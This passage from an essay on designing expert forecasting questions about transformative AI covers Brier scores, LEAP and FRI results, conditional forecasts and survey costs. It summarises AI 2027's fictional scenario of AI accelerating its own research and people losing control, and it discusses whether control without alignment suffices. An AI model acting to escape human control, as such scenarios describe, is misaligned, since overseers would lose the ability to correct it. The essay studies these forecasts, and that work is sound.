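| Chance given to 2040 | Brier penalty | Implied chance by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 3% |
| 60% | 0.16 | 7% |
| 81% | 0.04 | 12% |

Anyone who expected AI to improve steadily would have put less of the probability in the first year or two, so the true figures are even lower. A forecast can therefore favor the right outcome for 2040 and still imply very poor expectations for 2026. Mathematicians deciding what to work on in 2026 needed a good forecast for that year more than one for 2040.

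Early results also give a biased view of long-range forecasts. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve early only as "yes", because "no" can't be confirmed until the deadline. Anyone who scored LEAP's 2040 questions today would count only AI's successes and conclude that the panel had been too cautious, even if all its probabilities were right.

### LEAP's questions for 2026

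Questions with near dates avoid that problem, and two of them already suggest the same conclusion as the tournament. In November and December 2025, LEAP asked how well the best model would do on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

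The experts' median forecast for 2030 had come true about five years early. But a reader pointed out under FRI's post that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had each solved a different problem, for a total of three. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so a forecast of 14% amounts to two correct answers.

The second question was about METR's estimates of how long a software task AI can complete with 80% success. In April and May 2026 the best result was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for the Mythos preview. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this was already within the range of the predictions, with over seven months left in the year. Stronger models have come out since, so the year will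 probably end well above the forecast.

LEAP is too new to have a proper track record. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the whole field. FRI hopes to identify the most accurate panellists and see what they expect on other subjects. Two questions are too few for that, especially since both concern AI that writes software.

### Older forecasts of technology

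Researchers have graded much larger collections of forecasts about other technologies. In *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only method and time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Near-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones.

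The researchers graded forecasts on whether the event had happened at all and whether it had happened when predicted. Methods that relied on experts produced the most forecasts that eventually came true, while quantitative methods were best on timing. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so the recent tendency to underestimate AI doesn't apply to technology forecasting in general.

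Kott and Perconti (2018) graded forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They rated overall accuracy as quite high, but found that it differed greatly between technologies for handling information and those with physical effects. AI Impacts' milestones divide roughly the same way, into information tasks such as mathematics and programming and physical tasks such as laundry and wiring.

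Neither study shows whether a survey team should ask for votes or probabilities. In Fye and colleagues' comparison, "quantitative" mostly describes how forecasters arrive at a prediction, for instance by extending a trend in past data. An expert who writes "70%" from intuition is still using expert judgement. FRI's result fits this distinction, because the trend-extending rule outperformed the individuals who stated probabilities.

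### Whether the format made a difference

The results so far can't show whether experts are more accurate when asked for probabilities than when asked to vote. Pew and Elon's panels were mostly internet specialists and enthusiasts, who forecast broad social changes six to 15 years ahead. In the questions that have resolved, FRI's participants forecast test scores and prices about three years ahead. If one group did better, the reason could be the people, the subject, the time horizon or the format. No study has varied only the format of questions about technology and then compared the answers with the outcomes.

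Large collections of numerical forecasts have often done well. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. This suggests that the trouble with AI forecasts comes more from the subject than from the use of numbers, but the analysis included no votes for comparison.

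AI Impacts could run a narrower test now. In 2016 it randomly assigned researchers either to name years or to give probabilities for fixed years. The first fixed year was ten years away and has just arrived. The two groups often disagreed. For example, those who named years gave AI an even chance of composing a top-40 song within ten years, while those who gave probabilities put it at 27.5%. The first answer gets a Brier penalty of 0.25 either way, while the second gets 0.53 if a judge decides that the song is feasible and 0.08 if not. Levermore couldn't score the second group in 2023, but a judge could now score both groups on all 32 tasks. The tasks overlap too much to count as 32 separate trials, but the scores would be the first evidence of which wording produces more accurate forecasts from AI researchers.

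Panels that gave probabilities still made large errors. In 2022, both experts and superforecasters thought AI was unlikely to win Olympiad gold by 2025, so a yes-or-no vote would very probably have been wrong too. The vote also would not have shown that experts gave this outcome nearly four times the probability that superforecasters did. Because everyone gave numbers, FRI could measure how much more accurate the median forecast was than individual forecasts, and it found that simple rules did as well as the people.

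FRI had hoped that scoring the forecasts would show whose long-term warnings to trust, but participants who were more accurate on the 38 questions were neither more nor less worried than the others about existential risks by 2100. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

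## Choosing formats for questions about transformative AI

FRI can at least resolve its question about whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Most questions about transformative AI have no such clear test. No question format can remove all of this difficulty, because some of it comes from the subject itself.

### What makes the subject hard to ask about

Experts disagree about what they are forecasting. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI and closely related ideas. One requires AI to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Another requires it to match the best professionals at almost every mental task, and a third requires a change in society as large as the industrial revolution. Sarma and colleagues also separate three stages: a system with a given ability exists, people use it widely, and its effects become measurable in jobs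 or productivity. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

AI's abilities are also uneven. In 2025, researchers graded GPT-5 on ten kinds of human mental ability and gave it 57% overall, with serious gaps in areas such as long-term memory. Experts asked when AI will reach "human level" must each decide how much such gaps matter, and they will decide differently.

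Several outcomes can occur together. AI could improve quickly in laboratories while the economy changes slowly, or bring large benefits and serious harm in the same year. AI also has no close precedent. American factories as a whole took two to four decades after adopting electricity to become more productive, but experts disagree about whether that history applies to software that companies can distribute almost instantly.

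Finally, descriptions of AI quickly go out of date. Four leading companies each released a major model within 25 days in late 2025, while Sarma and colleagues were writing their review.

### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Public debate often sets two works from April 2025 against each other. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues (2025) describe a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2026, its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. During 2027, its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at all tasks. The story has a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. Kokotajlo and his colleagues call it "one of many possible futures". They thought AGI was more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, but their median dates were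 later.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" two weeks later. In their newsletter of the same name, they explain that they expect AI to have profound effects, but gradually, because companies have to turn models into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. They don't think AI is about to stop improving. They also think people can control it without first solving alignment, the problem of training AI to act as people intend.

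Journalists like to contrast the two views. In Prospect in 2025, Ethan Zuckerman introduced Narayanan and Kapoor's work "against the backdrop of AI prophets like Kokotajlo". But that July, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* authors then set out their shared views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They use "strong AGI" for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply.

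| Question | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI a normal technology before strong AGI? | Broadly yes | Yes |
| When will strong AGI arrive? | More likely than not within a decade | Not soon |
| What if AI automates AI research? | Progress accelerates dramatically | Obstacles outside the AI systems still limit it |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence about automated research | Little about whether AI can do the job |
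| How can people keep AI safe? | Strong AGI makes alignment essential, because other controls will probably fail | Other controls can do much of the work |

Both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that it would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it within a decade. They agreed that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, that it should not control critical systems, and that developers should accept independent audits. They also expected AI to still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. That forecast looked doubtful within about a year, because AI solved famous mathematical problems in 2026, though a strict reader might not count mathematics as science.

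### What a forced choice would hide

Suppose a survey team turned the debate into a scenario pair:

- "Which is likelier? (a) By the end of 2027 AI has surpassed people at every task and they are losing control of it. (b) AI spreads through the economy over several decades, as electricity did, and people stay in control."

In late 2025 the median dates that Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. They would presumably have rejected (a) because of its date and voted with their critics. If the team had written "2045" instead, they might well have changed sides without changing their minds. (Their dates have since moved earlier. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027.)

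An expert who expects strong AGI by 2030 but slow economic change can't vote accurately either. Sarma and colleagues treat this view as a distinct position rather than a midpoint between the other two. Someone who expects AI to stagnate would have to tick (b), along with people who think it will be as important as electricity.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, divides the dispute into six parts, including whether advanced AI will spread slowly, whether there are strict limits on the speed of progress, and whether control without alignment is enough. Some of the six are about what governments should prepare for rather than what will happen. If an expert could accept or reject each part separately, there would be 64 possible combinations, but a question with two scenarios offers only two.

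Narayanan and Kapoor would object to letting experts accept some claims and reject others. They describe each worldview as a "tight bundle" and warn that people who mix the two risk contradicting themselves. If their own worldview is wrong, they expect most of it to be wrong. They may be right that the claims belong together, but separate questions would test this. If the bundles are as tight as they think, most experts' answers will fall into two clusters. They do allow one division, saying that a person can coherently accept their economic argument but not their argument about safety.

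### Matching the format to the purpose

A team should decide what it wants to learn before it writes any options:

| Purpose | Suitable format | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Find outcomes nobody has considered | An open question, asked first | "What might AI change by 2035 that few people are discussing?" |
| Measure what experts believe | Probabilities for single claims | "How likely is strong AGI by the end of 2035?" |
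| Find out who forecasts well | Probabilities or quantities with near dates and fixed rules | "What share of test flight bookings will the best AI system complete correctly in December 2027?" |
| Prepare for several futures | Contrasting scenarios without a vote, plus forecasts for each | "Which policies would help in both futures?" |

*AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" are most useful as a pair for the last purpose. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts to organise scenarios, not as single dates to plan around. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and an official could likewise test a policy against both accounts. Independent audits and more technical expertise in government pass this test, since both sides recommend them. A plan to retrain workers only after unemployment rises might suit a gradual transition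 but come too late in a fast one.

### Rebuilding the question

To measure what experts believe, the team could start by asking 30 or 40 of them only an open question about AI in 2035. The experts should not see any scenarios beforehand, because lists strongly affect what people mention. Their replies might include a possibility that neither work emphasises, such as governments banning strong AGI after someone has built it.

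The next task is to split the bundle into separate questions. Sarma and colleagues' three main points of disagreement are a good guide: whether current methods can reach AGI, how fast AI would then improve, and how fast it would change the economy. Safety needs its own question. The team has to choose what "people stay in control" means, since it could mean that no AI system has caused a disaster or that people could still switch every system off.

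Some combinations are still worth asking about, because the main dispute is partly over whether strong AGI would quickly transform the economy. The team could define fast growth as an average of more than 4% a year in the United States from 2031 to 2035, which is about the rate from 1951 to 1973. It could then ask for probabilities that add up to 100%:

| Situation at the end of 2035 | One imaginary expert's answer |
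|---|---|
| Strong AGI exists, with fast growth | 15% |
| Strong AGI exists, without fast growth | 25% |
| No strong AGI, but AI is much better than in 2026, with fast growth | 5% |
| No strong AGI, but AI is much better than in 2026, without fast growth | 43% |
| Slower than all of these: AI is little better than in 2026 | 10% |
| Other (please describe) | 2% |

If this expert had to choose between the first and fourth rows, she would pick the fourth, and the team would count her as a believer in normal technology. But in her full answer, she gives strong AGI a 40% chance. She also thinks fast growth would be unlikely even with strong AGI, at 15 out of 40, or 37.5%. She could put stagnation in the fifth row and the ban on strong AGI under "other".

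A table with six rows might lead a forecaster to spread probability evenly across them. To check, the team could show the table to a random half of the panel and ask the other half directly for the probability of strong AGI. An even split would give strong AGI a probability of one third in the table, where it appears in two of the six rows, and one half in the direct question, where it is one of two possible answers. If the number of options strongly affects forecasts, the direct question should therefore produce higher figures.

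Forecasts for 2035 also need indicators with earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and for AI that automates more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to reconsider a late date for AGI. An indicator helps separate two views only if their holders expect different results. Reliable flight booking by 2029 would be a poor choice, because both sides agree in their joint essay that AI might still fail at it. Faster AI research is a better indicator, since Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself.

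Each indicator needs its own result. A writer for Second Thoughts, a website about AI, noted that progress had been about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted, but that AI was speeding up AI research by only 17% of the predicted amount. Both figures were the forecasters' own estimates. The writer considered the research speedup the most important part of the forecast. The gap may have narrowed since. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in the period up to October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

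The choice of measure also matters for adoption because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, people can have access to a tool without using it. In 2025, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users turned to them on a given day. Hours of work done with AI would be a better indicator than the number of accounts.

Last, the team should ask experts for their reasons. In the 2025–26 survey of economists and AI experts, Karger and colleagues offered ten $500 prizes to the experts who best explained their forecasts. They used one language model to find the main arguments and another to count them, and people checked the list. The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth despite powerful AI was that it would spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers had. A team that collected only growth rates would have missed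 this argument, which is much the same as Narayanan and Kapoor's.

### Separating the expert's view from the panel's

Somebody will have to judge in 2035 whether strong AGI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people will necessarily know, even afterwards. A later panel could give a verdict, but LEAP's experience shows how easily readers mistake a forecast of a verdict for a forecast of the world. After that dispute, titotal proposed asking about them separately. Adapted to this example, the questions are:

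- A: "What is the probability that strong AGI will exist at the end of 2035?"
- B: "What is the probability that the panel's most common answer will be that it exists?"
- C: "If it does exist, what percentage of the panel will say so?"

Two experts who both answer 40% to B may have quite different views of AI, which their answers to A and C would reveal. If three questions are too many, titotal would drop B or C. Scoring C is a small problem because it depends on whether the respondent herself thinks strong AGI has arrived, so the team would have to ask her again in 2035.

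The summary also has to keep the labels. Karger and colleagues' online summary reported the 14% probability that economists gave to a "rapid" verdict as the chance of rapid progress "materializing".

### Forecasts that depend on a scenario

A conditional forecast is an expert's estimate of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. If p is the probability of strong AGI, an expert's overall growth forecast should be

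p × growth with strong AGI + (1 − p) × growth without it

These two imaginary experts give the same overall forecast:

| Chance of strong AGI | Growth without it | Growth with it | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% | 8.4% | 3.0% |
| 60% | 2.4% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Suppose two experts forecast the same overall economic growth. One thinks strong AGI is unlikely but would transform the economy, while the other thinks it is likely but would change growth only modestly. A survey of overall growth alone would show them in perfect agreement.

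Karger and colleagues found something similar in real forecasts. They asked for American growth overall and also on the assumption of slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. These are the median forecasts of average annual growth in 2045–49:

| Respondents | Overall | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
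| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists' and AI experts' forecasts differ by half a percentage point overall but by 1.8 points if AI progress is rapid. Karger and colleagues calculate that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they have different views of what highly capable AI would do, and less because they have different views of how soon it will exist. This contradicts an earlier argument that economists and technologists mostly disagree about capabilities. It also suggests that a vote on "fast" or "slow" AI would miss much of what these experts disagree about.

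The same method can link forecasts to decisions. Sarma and colleagues note that an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a policy would change that chance. Karger and colleagues asked about the effects of six policies, and economists predicted that job retraining would raise labour-force participation by one percentage point, or about 2.76 million people, if AI progress were rapid.

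The difference between two conditional forecasts isn't purely the effect of AI, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge, because a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from today's in other ways. Nobody can score forecasts for a scenario that doesn't happen. Karger and colleagues also used LEAP's three bundled scenarios and treated them as covering every case, so any problems with those descriptions affect the forecasts.

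### What better questions cost

Karger and colleagues' survey took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) finished. Economists with more than 20 years' experience made up 57% of the group they had drawn up but only 26% of the final sample. The final sample included just two of the most famous names. The survey's length may have discouraged busy professors, though people may have declined for other reasons. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for experience and location.

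Complicated questions also produce more mistakes. An expert's overall forecast should lie between her lowest and highest conditional forecasts. Karger and colleagues asked experts to check answers that broke this rule and removed any that still broke it. They kept the growth forecasts of 64 of 69 economists. Members of the public could not correct their answers, and only 261 of 401 remained.

Testing two wordings also requires more respondents. Suppose a panel has 120 experts and their probabilities vary with a standard deviation of 30 points, as in the survey of AI researchers about subjective experience. With 60 experts answering each wording, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 11 points between the averages, so a small panel can detect only large wording effects.

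A team can save time by giving each expert only some of the questions. Karger and colleagues showed each respondent ten of 43 occupation types, chosen at random. Fewer people then answer each question, but they are less likely to be tired. A team with ten minutes of each expert's time could ask for the probability of strong AGI, growth with and without it, and a sentence of explanation. A separate group could answer the open question.

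### When a pair is enough

An either-or question still works when the answer only has to start a conversation and nobody needs to publish the count. Asking workshop participants to choose between *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" takes a minute, and those who refuse to choose may have the most interesting reasons.

A short multiple-choice question can also sort respondents by outlook. Karger and colleagues asked people which of three statements about AI and growth was closest to their view. In the mildest, AI matters about as much as social media, and in the strongest it matters more than the industrial revolution. The answers help researchers compare how different camps forecast, as long as nobody presents them as the odds that each statement will come true.

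An either-or forecasting question is reasonable if the two options differ on one point, exactly one of them must come true, and the decision depends only on which is more likely. "Will the American economy grow by more than 4% a year on average from 2031 to 2035, or not?" meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on who is asking. A finance ministry that would need new tax plans even at a 10% chance of such growth should ask for the probability instead.
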